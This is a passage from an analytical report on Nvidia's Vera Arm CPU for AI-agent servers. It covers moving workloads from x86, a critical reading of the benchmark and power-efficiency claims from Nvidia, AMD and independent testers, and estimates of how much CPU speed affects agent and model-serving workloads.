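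| Item | What happens to it |
|---|---|
| The 300 virtual machines | They stay on the x86 hosts, unchanged |
| Model weights, documents and order data | The staff copy them as they are, since both kinds of CPU store numbers in the same byte order |
| Python scripts | They run unchanged if every package they use has an Arm version |
| A GPU program written in-house | The GPU part stays the same, but the part that runs on the CPU needs recompiling |
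| An in-house pricing program in C++ | The staff recompile and retest it |
| Containers from outside suppliers | The server downloads Arm versions where they exist |
| A tax module that its vendor sells only for x86 | It stays on an x86 host, and the agent calls it over the network |

None of the 300 virtual machines can move to the new server. To move a running machine between hosts, a hypervisor copies its memory and CPU registers, and the copy carries on from the same instruction. Vera's Arm processor can't run those x86 instructions. Shutting the machine down first doesn't help, because its disk holds an x86 operating system. A company generally can't move a running machine between Intel and AMD hosts either, but it can shut the machine down and start it again on the other host.

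The pricing program may need more than a recompile. If its programmers used special x86 instructions to speed up the arithmetic, they have to rewrite those parts. Programs with several threads can also contain bugs that don't show up on x86. For example, one thread might store an order's total and then set a flag to show that the total is ready, while a second thread waits for the flag and reads the total. An x86 CPU makes the two writes visible to other cores in the order the first thread made them. On an Arm CPU, the flag may become visible to the second core before the total does, unless the program explicitly enforces the order, and the second thread then reads an old total. This might happen once in a million orders, so an ordinary test could easily miss it.

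Breakdowns are a bigger worry. With 20 similar hosts, the wholesaler can keep a twentieth of its capacity free and restart a failed host's programs on the others. No other machine in the building can currently take over from the Vera server. The wholesaler could buy a second one, which doubles the cost, or keep x86 versions of the agent's containers ready and rent a GPU in the cloud until the repair is done. A different kind of Arm server might not help, because VMware's preview doesn't support moving virtual machines even between Ampere and Grace hosts. The wholesaler could also decide that the agent isn't important enough to need a spare.

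### A server bought only for AI

Little in the wholesaler's table is difficult, because the company bought the server for something new. The model, the software that runs it and the sandboxes are all available for Arm Linux, and the old programs can stay where they are. This is the best reply to Howdyshell and is close to Carter's point about specific workloads.

Some agents do need x86, though. If the wholesaler's programmers use a coding agent to maintain the pricing program for the 20 old hosts, the agent should test its changes on x86, as the program will run there. A test that passes in a sandbox on Vera doesn't show that the x86 version works, especially if the program has separate code for each kind of CPU. The company could send those tests to an x86 server, but then Vera's fast cores wouldn't shorten the agent's wait for the results.

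Maintaining a second set of Linux installations, security programs and tests takes roughly the same effort for one Vera server as for many. If it took 40 working days a year (an invented figure), that would be 40 days per server for a company with one server, but only two for a company with twenty. The work is easier to justify for a large company with a big AI project than for one that wants to try a single machine, so Nvidia may find it harder to win the trial order than the order after it.

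Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer cloud customers Arm chips of their own design, and Golden says that such systems have proved cost-effective for production work in large clouds. That is good evidence that ordinary server software runs well on Arm. It is less relevant to the work inside a company's own data center, because a cloud provider manages the hypervisor and hardware, and often the database. A cloud customer can also rent one Arm machine for an afternoon to test it, and return it if the test goes badly.

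The easiest enterprises to win may therefore be those that already run their own programs on Arm in the cloud. They have Arm versions of their containers, and their programmers have probably found most of the hidden bugs. Other companies can also start in the cloud. Oracle has rented out Vera itself since October, so before ordering a server they can test their programs on a rented machine for a few days to see which ones fail.

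## Whether Vera is faster than Intel's and AMD's CPUs

A company that already has Arm versions of its programs still needs a reason to choose Vera, and the main one Nvidia offers is speed. Speed can mean how quickly one core finishes a job, how much work a whole server completes per second, or how much it completes per watt. A chip can lead on one of these measures and trail on another, and Nvidia and AMD have each published comparisons that favor their own chips.

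### The first outside test

Nvidia let the first outside tester use Vera in May 2026, at its headquarters in Santa Clara. Larabel (2026) reported the results in *NVIDIA Vera CPU Benchmarks* for Phoronix, a website that tests hardware on Linux. The machine had a single Vera chip with a power limit of 450 watts. Larabel used version 16.1 of GCC, a free and widely used compiler, which can optimize programs for Vera's cores.

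The test conditions favored Nvidia. *NVIDIA's Vera Whitepaper Has a Thread Loose* (Cozma and Lam, 2026) points out that Nvidia chose which kinds of program Larabel could run and didn't allow monitoring of power or clock rate. Larabel also had only one day with the machine, a pre-production model. The programs compiled code, ran Python and Java, compressed files, encoded video and queried databases. Larabel called them a "small subset" of the usual tests, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia offers restricted access to Vera CPU*, though Phoronix already runs them on other servers.

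Across all the tests, Vera was 10 percent faster than AMD's EPYC 9575F, a Turin chip with 64 cores that run at up to 5 gigahertz. It was 55 percent faster than Intel's 128-core Xeon 6980P and 63 percent faster than Grace.

These figures are geometric means. To get one, a tester multiplies the speed ratios from *n* tests and takes the *n*th root, so a chip that is twice as fast in one test and half as fast in another comes out level. A few big wins can still outweigh many narrow defeats. A chip that loses seven tests out of ten by 3 percent and wins the other three by 50 percent has a lead of

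(0.97^7 × 1.5^3)^(1/10) ≈ 1.11

or 11 percent. Those numbers are invented, but Vera's results had a similar pattern. Tom's Hardware noted that it ran close to the AMD chips but didn't win most tests outright. Its overall lead came partly from very large wins in the ClickHouse database, a set of Java programs and a mathematical test written in the language Lua.

The 9575F also has only 64 cores, so Vera's 10 percent lead came with 38 percent more cores. That doesn't prove AMD's cores are faster, because some programs leave many cores idle. When Phoronix divided results by the number of cores, Vera came first at compiling the Linux kernel, and only the 9575F beat it at compiling gem5, a program for simulating computers.

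Nvidia says Vera compiled the kernel in 20 seconds, the fastest time Phoronix had measured, and did twice as much of this work per core as a 128-core processor. If so, the 128-core chip needed about 27 or 28 seconds, because it has 1.45 times as many cores as Vera (20 × 2 ÷ 1.45). That doubling per core would therefore shorten a programmer's wait for the finished kernel by a little over a quarter.

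Vera's clearest advantage was in memory bandwidth. Phoronix ran STREAM Triad, a test that reads two long lists of numbers, combines them and writes the result to a third. Vera reached about 1.1 terabytes per second, or 90 percent of its theoretical bandwidth, which Nvidia says is the highest percentage of any CPU Phoronix has tested.

### The October tests

Phoronix tested Vera again in October, this time with power readings. ServerNews' *NVIDIA Vera показал превосходство над чипами AMD и Intel в HPC-бенчмарках* (2026) reports the results for a server with two Vera chips running scientific programs, including OpenFOAM, which simulates the flow of air and liquids, and the weather model WRF. Phoronix compared the Vera chips with pairs of AMD's 64-core EPYC 9575F, AMD's 128-core EPYC 9755 and Intel's Xeon 6980P.

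The Vera server was the fastest on the geometric mean. Every server had 1.5 terabytes of memory, and the Intel one had fast MRDIMMs, which AMD did not use when it tested the same Xeon in July. Vera did especially well in programs that read a lot of memory. Its clock rate typically peaked at 3.2 to 3.3 gigahertz, compared with 3.9 for the Xeon, 4.3 for the EPYC 9755 and 5.0 for the EPYC 9575F. Its lead at a lower clock rate supports Nvidia's claim that its cores do more in each cycle, although the memory must account for some of the lead.

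The two Vera chips drew 842 watts on average and 1,044 at peak. ServerNews describes this as similar to two EPYC 9755s and slightly below two EPYC 9575Fs, while the Xeons drew close to a kilowatt. A chip that finishes sooner at the same power uses less energy per job, so Vera was the most efficient of the four on this set of programs.

However, the power readings may not cover the same parts in each server. Vera's peak works out to 522 watts per chip, well above its 450-watt rating. Either the chip briefly exceeded its limit or the figure includes its memory, which Larabel put at around 50 watts or less in May. If Vera's readings include memory and AMD's don't, Vera's energy advantage is larger than the readings suggest.

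Nvidia itself made a much bolder claim in November, advertising 2.4 times the performance per watt in OpenFOAM, according to 24/7 Wall St. That is plausible for a program limited by memory bandwidth, but it is weak evidence of how Vera performs on agents' scripts, many of which need much less bandwidth.

At the end of October, Tom's Hardware published its own test of a standalone Vera server, which came closer to the work agents do. In *Benchmarking Nvidia’s Vera CPU for the data center*, Vera beat the Intel and AMD chips in Python, the language of many agents' scripts, and no rival matched its memory bandwidth. The reviewer, Jake Roach, saw "strong indicators" that the chip would be useful for agents but noted that no standard benchmark yet measures the CPU's part in a complete agent task. He also doubted the suggestion in Nvidia's marketing that it had designed Vera specifically for agents,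 because the surge in demand was only about six months old.

### How SPECrate works

Both Nvidia and AMD rely on SPEC CPU 2026, a set of programs from an industry body that publishes standard benchmarks. The set has two kinds of test. SPECspeed measures how quickly a computer finishes one copy of a program, while SPECrate runs many copies at once, usually one for each thread. The SPECrate score for one program is

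number of copies × (time on a reference computer ÷ time on the tested server)

Suppose a program takes 1,000 seconds on the reference computer. A server that runs 352 copies at once and finishes them all in 400 seconds scores 352 × 1,000 ÷ 400 = 880. The overall score is the geometric mean of the scores for all the programs.

The results Nvidia published in its July white paper cover only the integer programs, which do tasks such as compiling code and compressing data rather than calculating with decimals. A server with two pre-production Vera chips scored 925 and one with two EPYC 9755s scored 898, so Vera's lead in total work was 3 percent.

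Nvidia drew more attention to its 50 percent lead per core. Dividing each score by the number of cores gives 5.3 points for Vera and 3.5 for AMD's chip. Vera also won every integer program when only one thread was running. ServeTheHome thought Vera would still have won all of them against a 5-gigahertz Turin chip, whose clock rate is about 20 percent higher than the 9755's.

Nvidia based some of its other figures on a selection of these programs. Futurum Group's *NVIDIA Aims Vera Rubin at Agentic Post-Training With Proven CoreWeave Results* repeats the company's claim that Vera has 1.8 times the performance of a 128-core Turin chip on "agentic" work. The figure is presumably per core, since the two servers' total scores were almost equal. Cozma and Lam object that Nvidia simply took four programs from the set and called them agentic benchmarks. They consider Vera a fast chip and think Nvidia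 didn't need to present it this way.

### Why AMD's chip has two scores

Nvidia ran its own test of the AMD server and got 898, which is lower than other results for the same chip. Nvidia's scores are estimates, the label SPEC requires for any score that hasn't gone through its formal submission and review process, even if the company ran the programs. Official results for servers with two EPYC 9755s exceed 1,000, and those for servers with the denser Turin chips, which have up to 192 cores, exceed 1,200. By these scores, Vera does less total work than either type of AMD server.

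Much of the difference comes from the compiler. The AMD servers that scored above 1,000 used AMD's own compiler, while Nvidia compiled the programs for both chips with GCC. In ServeTheHome's *Normalizing NVIDIA Vera Benchmarks to AMD EPYC Turin A Framework*, Patrick Kennedy puts the gap at about 16 percent and sees merit in both methods. Many programmers use GCC, and agents will probably use it when they compile code. But companies often include official SPEC scores in their requirements for server bids.

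Comparing a tuned AMD score with an untuned Vera score isn't entirely fair either. According to Larabel, programmers need GCC 16.1 or newer to optimize for Vera's cores, but Nvidia used version 15.2 in the white paper. Shilov (2026) reported in *Nvidia claims Vera CPU can gain up to 39% performance boost* that Nvidia said in November that optimizing software for Vera could make it up to 39 percent faster. The average gain must be smaller, but a newer compiler might well raise Vera's score above 925.

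An enterprise may not benefit from either company's tuning, because vendors often compile their software with settings that work on many different CPUs.

### The choice of opponent

Kennedy also argues that Nvidia picked the wrong AMD chip. The EPYC 9755 dates from 2024, and Nvidia published its white paper just before AMD presented Venice. The 9755's 128 cores also share its power, so under load they run 10 to 28 percent slower than those in Turin chips with fewer cores. The 64-core EPYC 9575F, which AMD markets for its speed per core, would have been a closer match. So would the 96-core EPYC 9655, which has nearly as many cores as Vera.

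In official tests, AMD's 9575F scores about 4.8 to 5.0 points per core, so Vera's 5.3 is only 6 to 10 percent higher, and AMD's chip beats Vera on a few of the individual programs. Vera still does far more total work because it has 24 more cores.

Nvidia's figures for memory bandwidth also depend on the number of cores. The white paper lists 12.7 gigabytes per second per core for Vera and 3.1 for the EPYC 9755, a ratio of about four to one. ServeTheHome points out that Nvidia divided AMD's bandwidth by 128 and its own by 88. Dividing AMD's total by 96 instead would give 4.1 per core and a ratio of about three to one. Vera would still have a large lead, as one would expect from a chip whose memory is two years newer.

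Another objection is that the delays between AMD's chiplets don't normally affect agents' sandboxes. These sandboxes usually have one to four cores, which fit in a single cluster on an AMD chip, and an operating system normally keeps a sandbox's threads together there. Kennedy accepts that Vera has a real advantage if a poorly configured system scatters the threads across the chip.

The advantage also depends on the size of the job. A program that needs 128 cores can run on one EPYC 9755, but on Vera it needs 40 cores from the second chip. Vera does best with jobs that are too big for one cluster of AMD cores but fit on one Vera chip. In Nvidia's test of PageRank, Google's method of ranking web pages by their links, 32 Vera cores were 29.3 times as fast as one, while the AMD system improved only a little more than tenfold.

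Kennedy also warns buyers to check whether a chart shows speed per thread or per core. On AMD's Zen 5, running a second thread raises a core's total output by 32 to 33 percent, so a test with one thread per core leaves out about a quarter of what the core can do. Such a test is the right measure for a single urgent script on a lightly loaded server, but it underrates the AMD chip on a server running many agents. Nvidia's SPECrate scores don't have this problem, because those runs load both threads on every core.

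### AMD's answer with Venice

Following Nvidia's white paper, AMD ran the same SPEC programs on Venice with the same version of GCC. At its July event, it claimed 2.2 times Vera's throughput and 1.2 times its speed per core. The two claims come from different chips, as Tom's Hardware's *AMD exec was ‘very happy’ to see Nvidia‘s Vera performance results* explained. A pair of 256-core chips scored 2,070, while a pair of 96-core chips scored 1,210.

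The following table compares the scores, each from a pair of chips. The last two columns divide each score by the number of cores and by the CPUs' rated power.

| CPU | Who ran the test | Score | Points per core | Points per rated watt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vera, 88 cores | Nvidia | 925 | 5.3 | 1.03 |
| EPYC 9755, 128 cores | Nvidia | 898 | 3.5 | 0.90 |
| EPYC 9755, 128 cores | Official results | Over 1,000 | Over 3.9 | Over 1.0 |
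| Dense Turin, up to 192 cores | Official results | Over 1,200 | Over 3.1 | Over 1.2 |
| Venice, 96 cores | AMD | 1,210 | 6.3 | 1.01 |
| Venice, 256 cores | AMD | 2,070 | 4.0 | 1.73 |

AMD's two margins over Vera come from different Venice chips. The 256-core model does more than twice as much total work as Vera, but about a quarter less per core. The 96-core model does 20 percent more work per core and 31 percent more in total.

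AMD tested that 96-core chip at 600 watts, but Tom's Hardware could not find a 96-core product with that rating. The 96-core EPYC 9686F that AMD sells is rated at 500 watts, so it may be slower than the chip AMD tested. The test chip did 31 percent more work than Vera at a power rating a third higher, so the two were about equally efficient.

The last column leaves out memory, where Vera saves power. One guess, based on Nvidia's figure of well over 100 watts for many DDR5 servers, is that memory uses 40 watts per Vera chip and 150 per AMD chip. With those figures included, Vera does about 17 percent more work per watt than the 96-core Venice and roughly matches the dense Turin chips. The 256-core Venice still does about 46 percent more per watt than Vera. Rated power is only a rough guide to real consumption, but a gap that wide would be hard to close with better memory alone.

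AMD said it hadn't finished tuning Venice, and Nvidia can presumably improve its score with a newer compiler. Both companies also left out floating-point programs, which calculate with decimals. Phoronix's October tests suggest that Vera does well on these programs against Turin and Xeon 6, at least when memory bandwidth matters, but the tests didn't include Venice.

### AMD's 100-kilowatt rack

AMD had made a much larger claim in June, before it had any SPEC scores for Vera. AMD's *Agentic AI Needs Rack-Scale CPU Performance* (2026) estimates how much work a rack limited to 100 kilowatts can do. By its estimate, a rack of Turin servers would do 2.37 times as much work as a rack of Vera servers, and a rack of Venice servers 3.30 times as much. Even a rack using Intel's Xeon 6980P, which was well behind Vera in Phoronix's tests two weeks earlier, would do 1.46 times as much.

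AMD's *Performance Projections Methodology* (2026) explains how the company reached these figures:

1. AMD started with its earlier tests of a server with two 72-core Grace chips, on six kinds of program.
2. It multiplied every Grace result by 1.63, the average gain from Grace to Vera in Phoronix's May test, and used the product as Vera's result.
3. It estimated each server's power from the CPUs' ratings and the other components. A Turin or Xeon server needs 1.18 times as much as a Vera server, and a Venice server 1.41 times as much.
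4. It worked out how many servers fit. For every 100 Vera servers, a rack with the same power limit holds 85 with Turin or Xeon, or 71 with Venice.
5. It multiplied the number of servers by the work each one does.

Venice was an estimate as well, at about 1.7 times Turin's performance. The results, with Vera's rack set to 1, were:

| Program | Xeon 6980P | Turin, 192 cores | Venice, 256 cores |
|---|---|---|---|
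| SPECrate 2017, integer | 1.47 | 1.60 | 2.40 |
| Java on a server | 2.34 | 2.93 | 3.76 |
| NGINX web server | 1.18 | 2.37 | 3.30 |
| Redis | 1.31 | 2.23 | 3.10 |
| Memcached, an in-memory cache | 0.93 | 2.49 | 3.47 |
| MySQL transactions | 1.99 | 2.91 | 4.05 |

Overclock3D's *AMD claims huge CPU advantage over Nvidia’s “Vera” chips* called this "guesswork based on guesswork". The second step is the weak point, because AMD took the factor of 1.63, an average for programs that Nvidia selected, and applied it to web servers and caches, which may have gained much more or much less. Vera has 1.22 times as many cores as Grace, and Nvidia says each one completes 1.5 times as many instructions per cycle. Together these would give a factor of 1.83 at the same clock rate, without counting Vera's second thread per core. A program that keeps every core busy could therefore gain more than AMD assumed.

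The Xeon figure shows how far off the method can be. If a Xeon rack does 1.46 times as much work as a Vera rack with 0.85 times as many servers, each Xeon server does about 1.7 times as much as a Vera server. But in the Phoronix test that supplied AMD's multiplier, a Vera chip was 1.55 times as fast as the Xeon. The programs in AMD's list are different and use many cores more fully, but the gap seems too wide for the choice of programs to explain.

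The SPECrate row can be checked against the scores from July. AMD's model implies that a Venice server does 3.4 times the work of a Vera server (2.40 ÷ 0.71). In July, AMD measured only 2.2 times Nvidia's score. With that figure, and AMD's own estimate of the power, Venice's advantage per rack falls from 2.40 to about 1.6:

(2,070 ÷ 925) × 0.71 ≈ 1.59

For the dense Turin chips, a score of 1,200 gives an advantage of about 1.1 times instead of 1.60. The June figures use the 2017 version of SPEC and the July scores use the 2026 version, which may explain part of the difference. AMD still leads in total work on this test, but by much less than it first claimed. Its method also underestimated the 96-core Venice's lead per core, giving 11 percent where AMD later measured 20 percent.

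### Nvidia's 100-megawatt data center

In November, Nvidia published its own power comparison for a 100-megawatt data center. Coutand reports that Vera can serve 1.6 times as many agents per watt as the fastest x86 CPU and runs agents twice as fast as the most energy-efficient one. Coutand doesn't name either x86 chip or say whether the power includes memory and cooling.

Both companies hold power fixed, but AMD counts the work done per second, however long each job takes, while Nvidia measures how many agents a site can serve and how fast each one runs. Nvidia's 100-megawatt site has a thousand times the power of AMD's rack, but it also holds about a thousand times as many servers of every kind, so the difference in size doesn't change the ratios. Nvidia also compares itself with a different competitor in each of its two figures.

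An invented example shows how both companies could be right. Each row gives the cores that fit within the same amount of power.

| CPU | Cores | Seconds per job | Jobs per second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vera | 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 |
| Fast x86 chip | 625 | 1 | 625 |
| Efficient x86 chip | 2,400 | 2 | 1,200 |

Nvidia reports that, with one agent per core, Vera serves 1.6 times as many agents as the fast x86 chip and finishes each job twice as quickly as the efficient one. The efficient chip does 20 percent more work in total than Vera, so AMD would claim the lead on that measure. A company that runs reports overnight might prefer the efficient chip, while one whose customers are waiting for an answer might choose Vera.

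Nvidia also says Vera has "leading energy efficiency" against the most efficient x86 CPU, but Coutand gives no number. If that CPU is the 256-core Venice, the claim is hard to reconcile with the SPECrate scores, in which Venice did far more work per rated watt. Nvidia's claim of a twofold speed lead would also be more plausible against an older or slower chip, since a fully loaded Vera core does only about 1.3 times as much work as a core in the 256-core Venice.

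### What this means for a server with two CPUs

A Vera RTX Pro server doesn't fit either company's model, because the buyer can't trade CPU power for more servers in the same way. The designs announced so far have at most two CPUs, and GPUs use most of the power in the larger designs. The relevant comparison is between the speeds of two chips, and the result depends on which chips are compared.

Outside tests support Nvidia on speed per core against the chips that Intel and AMD were selling before Venice. Vera is well ahead of the 128-core models and roughly level with or slightly ahead of AMD's fastest 64-core Turin. The dense Turin chips beat it in total integer work, but Vera is the better choice for scientific programs that depend on memory. In the October readings, a pair of Vera chips drew about as much power as a pair of EPYC 9755s, so switching to Vera won't free much power for GPUs.

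AMD's Venice probably takes back the lead in both total work and speed per core, though with a different model for each. The only evidence is AMD's own scores for its large SP7 chips. Vera's most direct rivals in this market will be the SP8 chips due in 2027, which have fewer cores and half as many memory channels, so the SP7 scores can't show how fast they will be.

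## How much the CPU matters in a GPU server

A faster CPU speeds up only the part of a job that runs on the CPU, and in a GPU server that part may be small. Nvidia's headline figure for the new machines is "up to 200x faster performance than x86 CPU-only servers" for tools that use its CUDA-X libraries. That compares a server with GPUs to one without, so it doesn't show how much difference the CPU makes. An x86 server with the same GPUs might do nearly as well.

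### The 200-fold claim

According to Martin, Nvidia has in mind programs for simulation, design, analytics, engineering and scientific computing. Nvidia's summary of the announcement doesn't name the program that reached 200 or the x86 server used for comparison. "Up to" means that 200 is the best result, so most programs presumably gain less.

Nvidia made the same kind of claim for the x86 versions in August 2025, advertising up to 45 times the performance and 18 times the energy efficiency of servers without GPUs, as SiliconANGLE (2025) reported. The rise from 45 to 200 doesn't measure Vera's contribution, because Nvidia may have used different programs, and Nvidia's Anne Hecht had described the 45 as an average. A buyer needs a comparison between two RTX Pro servers with different CPUs, but Martin noted that Nvidia's public materials don't include one.

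Many of an agent's tools can't use a GPU well. *Agentic CPU-GPU Scheduling for Heterogeneous AI Workloads* (2026) timed 19 tools on an AMD server CPU and an Nvidia workstation GPU. Eleven ran more than five times as fast on the GPU. Four ran at between half and five times their CPU speed, and three gained nothing because they had no GPU version. The last ran at less than half its CPU speed because moving its data to the GPU and back took 97.5 percent of the time. AI models such as speech recognizers did best on the GPU, while tools such as document parsers and log analyzers gain nothing.

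### A formula for the overall gain

Suppose a fraction *p* of a job's running time becomes *s* times as fast. If the whole job used to take one hour, the unchanged part still takes 1 − *p* hours and the rest now takes *p*/*s*. The job as a whole therefore becomes faster by a factor of

1 ÷ ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

The part of a job that a GPU can't speed up limits how much faster the whole job can run, a rule known as Amdahl's law. If a 100-minute analytics job includes 95 minutes of arithmetic that a GPU can do 200 times as fast, the arithmetic shrinks to about half a minute. The other five minutes remain, so the whole job runs 18.3 times as fast. Even an infinitely fast GPU couldn't make it run more than 20 times as fast.

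The same formula gives the effect of a new CPU. Nvidia says Vera completes tasks 1.8 times as fast as x86 CPUs, according to *Nvidia launches Vera CPU for agents* (Davison, 2026). The last column of the table instead uses 1.1, roughly Vera's lead per core over AMD's fastest Turin chip in the SPEC scores.

| Share of time spent on CPU work | Overall gain if the CPU is 1.8 times as fast | Overall gain if it is 1.1 times as fast |
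|---|---|---|
| 40 percent | 1.22 | 1.04 |
| 10 percent | 1.05 | 1.01 |

A buyer who expects Nvidia's 1.8x speedup would therefore get a 22 percent gain in a fairly CPU-heavy job, or 4 percent over a well-chosen x86 alternative.

The analytics job gives Nvidia a better argument. The five minutes left after the GPU has done its part make up 91 percent of the running time. If they are all CPU work, a CPU 1.8 times as fast cuts the total from about 5.5 minutes to 3.3, making the job about 1.7 times as fast. So the more work a company moves to its GPUs, the more the CPU matters for the rest. But if the five minutes are mostly spent reading from disks, a new CPU won't help much.

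### How agents divide their time

Researchers have found very different values of *p* for agents. *Towards Understanding, Analyzing, and Optimizing Agentic AI Execution*, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Intel, uses the most relevant hardware. One of its two machines pairs a 64-core Xeon 6 with the RTX Pro 6000, the GPU in Nvidia's new servers. The other pairs Nvidia's Grace with an H200, a faster GPU. The table gives the share of time that each agent spent on its tools, except for the math problems, where it gives the share not spent on the model.

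| Agent's job | Xeon 6 and RTX Pro 6000 | Grace and H200 |
|---|---|---|
| Answering questions from 115 gigabytes of documents | 81 to 83 percent | Up to 89 percent |
| Calculating the shapes of large molecules | 85 percent | 88 percent |
| Summarizing web pages | 48 to 55 percent | 40 to 45 percent |
| Writing and running code | 25 to 38 percent | Up to 65 percent |
| Solving math problems with an online calculator | About 12 percent | About 23 percent |

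The coding agent's model ran faster on the H200 than on the RTX Pro 6000, so running the code on the CPU took up a larger share of the total time. The slower RTX Pro 6000 makes the choice of CPU less important in an RTX Pro server than in Nvidia's rack-scale systems. All the models in this study were fairly small, with at most 32 billion parameters. A larger model would take longer to answer and reduce the CPU's share further.

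Intel sells CPUs and has an interest in showing that they matter. The paper's acknowledgments name no funder. But Souvik Kundu of Intel also co-wrote *Agentic AI Workload Characterization* (Yuan, Nayak and colleagues, 2026), in which the model's work dominated. Caching let the server reuse most of the input from earlier steps, so it mainly had to generate new tokens. The choice of tasks and models probably explains more of the difference in results than the authors' employers do.

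*Not All AI Agents Are Equal* (Choi, Park and colleagues, 2026) also reports large differences between tasks. The researchers, at Korea University and Microsoft Research Asia, ran the tools on a cloud machine with 24 virtual AMD cores and used Google's Gemini 3 Flash as the model. Local tools took 62 percent of the time when agents searched a document collection, 39 percent when they wrote code and 10.5 percent when they searched the web.

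Other studies of coding agents give broadly similar figures. *TomasuLLM* (2026) measured 35 and 40 percent on two benchmarks. *Rethinking AI Cloud Infrastructure for Agentic Serving Systems* (2026) found 13 to 48 percent, depending on the tasks and the program controlling the agent, which itself took up to another 9 percent. In the 144 tasks of *AgentCgroup* (2026), tools took 20 to 35 percent of active time on average, but from 0 to 86 percent in individual tasks. A company that chooses a server based on an average could therefore badly misjudge its own agents' workload.

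Benchmarks also differ from daily work. *TraceLab* (Zhu, Jacob and colleagues, 2026) collected 4,265 real sessions with the coding agents Claude Code and Codex from 43 developers. Tools took about 60 percent of the total response time, more than in most of the benchmarks. Yet the median time per request was only 0.3 seconds for tools, compared with 28.8 seconds for the model. Calls longer than a minute made up 4 percent of all tool calls but 85 percent of the tool time. For a typical request, even an infinitely fast CPU would make no noticeable difference. A faster CPU could save a lot of time on the few long calls, if those calls are CPU work.

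### Tool time that a new CPU can't shorten

Tool calls often spend much of their time waiting for something other than the server's CPU. The longest calls in Zhu and colleagues' study include some that start another agent and some that ask the developer a question, so the time goes on another model or a person's reply. In Choi and colleagues' web searches, 49 percent of the time went on waiting for outside websites and services. *SPORK* (2026) attributes 16 percent of the time to tools in a test with company databases and 37 percent in one where agents browsed the web. Most of that tool time was waiting for outside services, and the database test used an artificial delay of at least two seconds per call. *DynAMO* (2026), which covers agents that manage industrial equipment, puts tools at only 9 percent, also with simulated delays.

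Sometimes the tool itself uses a GPU. *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (Chang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a study from the Hong Kong University of Science and Technology, Alibaba and ByteDance, measured ten applications. In five of them, work outside the language model took about as much time as the model, or more. An agent that does machine-learning research spent 90 percent of its time running experiments, but these ran largely on GPUs. An agent that operates a desktop computer spent over 70 percent of its time in the sandbox that held the desktop, which is a better case for a fast CPU.

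Adiletta and colleagues tested how much a faster core helps by replaying recorded command-line tasks on an Intel desktop chip. Raising the clock rate from 2.5 to 5.5 gigahertz, a factor of 2.2, made the CPU side of the median task only 1.15 times as fast. According to the formula, this means that only about a quarter of the supposed CPU time depended on the speed of the core. The rest presumably went on disks, downloads and other waits. Doubling the speed of the main memory changed the median by about 1 percent, so Vera's high memory bandwidth would probably do little for a single agent of this kind.

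With eight agents on eight cores, the higher clock rate made the work run 1.34 times as fast, which implies that nearly half the running time depended on core speed. A busy server therefore benefits more from fast cores than a quiet one does.

These results lower the estimate for coding agents. If tools take 40 percent of an agent's time and a quarter of that depends on the core, *p* is 10 percent rather than 40, and a core 1.8 times as fast makes the agent 1.05 times as fast instead of 1.22. With the figure for eight agents, the speedup is about 1.09. The estimate is rough because the tests used a desktop chip with one small model, and Vera's caches and branch prediction might help where a higher clock rate didn't.

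### The number of agents a server can run

A company whose staff share a server may care more about how many agents the server can handle than about one agent's delay. While one agent's script runs on the CPU, the GPUs can serve other agents, so the number of agents depends on whether the CPU or the GPUs reach full capacity first.

Suppose an eight-GPU server has 176 CPU cores, and each task needs 30 seconds of one core and 2 seconds of one GPU (both times are invented). The CPUs could handle 176 ÷ 30 ≈ 5.9 tasks per second and the GPUs 8 ÷ 2 = 4, so the server completes 4 per second. Faster CPUs wouldn't raise that rate, though each agent would finish a little sooner. If each task instead needs 60 seconds of a core, the CPUs can handle only 2.9 per second. CPUs with 1.5 times the total throughput could handle 4.4, so the server would again complete 4, a gain of more than a third. In this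 second case, the server's output depends on the combined throughput of all its cores, which is where AMD's 192- and 256-core chips are strongest.

The Georgia Tech and Intel researchers reached this limit on both of their machines. When they doubled the number of simultaneous requests from 64 to 128, the programs outnumbered the CPU cores, and the step that summarizes web pages took about twice as long, while the model's time hardly changed. Those machines had 64 and 72 cores for a single GPU. Giga Computing's Vera server has 22 per GPU, so it could reach the limit with fewer requests per GPU.

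Memory can run out too. In Chang and colleagues' tests, the median sandbox needed 0.8 gigabytes at its peak, but one session reached 28 gigabytes while it compiled and tested code. The Vera server's maximum of 3 terabytes would hold about 107 sessions of that size at once. An x86 server with more memory slots could hold more.

StorageNewsletter's *Benchmark Study from DeepInfra Confirms Nvidia Vera CPU Outperforms Leading CPUs* reports that DeepInfra, an early Vera customer, replayed real traffic from its own agent and found that Vera could run up to 1.6 times as many agents at once. This result is more relevant to an enterprise than a SPEC score, but it is a best case from an Nvidia partner.

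Better software can bring similar gains on servers that companies already own, without a new CPU. *TomasuLLM* starts likely tool calls before the model has finished generating them, which made agents 1.27 to 1.35 times as fast. Choi and colleagues cut the average delay across a mixture of tasks by 32 percent by limiting how many tools could run at once and giving more cores to the tasks that needed them. That is a larger gain than the 1.22-times speedup from a much faster CPU in the table above.

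### Serving models

Even a server that runs no tools needs its CPU to split prompts into tokens and send work to the GPUs. *Characterizing CPU-Induced Slowdowns in Multi-GPU LLM Inference* (Chung, Jia and colleagues, 2026) varied the number of CPU cores while keeping the GPUs the same. With only one more core than GPUs, some requests got no answer within 200 seconds. With plenty of cores, the first token arrived 1.47 to 7.11 times as fast.

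When several GPUs share a model, they have to exchange results at each stage, so if the CPU is late sending instructions to one GPU, the others have to wait. The program that splits prompts into tokens adds to the delay by competing for the same CPU cores.

Buyers can avoid most of this by getting enough CPU cores. Chung and colleagues consider eight per GPU plentiful. One of their machines has that ratio, with two 32-core Xeons for eight RTX Pro 6000 cards, and Giga Computing's Vera server has almost three times as many cores per GPU. So a company that only serves models should see little difference between Vera and a decent x86 chip.

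Very long prompts are an exception. At every step of an agent's task, the CPU must split the entire conversation into tokens again, even when the GPU can reuse its earlier work. In the most extreme cases, this took up to 80 percent of the wait for the first token. At 80 percent, a core 1.8 times as fast would shorten the wait by a factor of about 1.55, while a core 1.1 times as fast would shorten it by a factor of about 1.08. The time to generate the rest of the answer would stay the same.

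Agents' scripts can also interfere with the model if both use the same CPU. *Measurement-Driven Diagnosis and Mitigation of Host-CPU Co-location Interference in Single-GPU LLM Serving* (2026) studies this on a server with two AMD CPUs. One protection it tests keeps the model's control program on the CPU nearest its GPU and moves everything else to the other CPU. An administrator could do this on any server with two CPUs, including one with Vera CPUs. Nvidia claims that Vera keeps its timing steady under load, which would help most when scripts and the model share a CPU, but nobody has yet published a test of this with GPUs attached.

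### Where the choice of CPU should change the result

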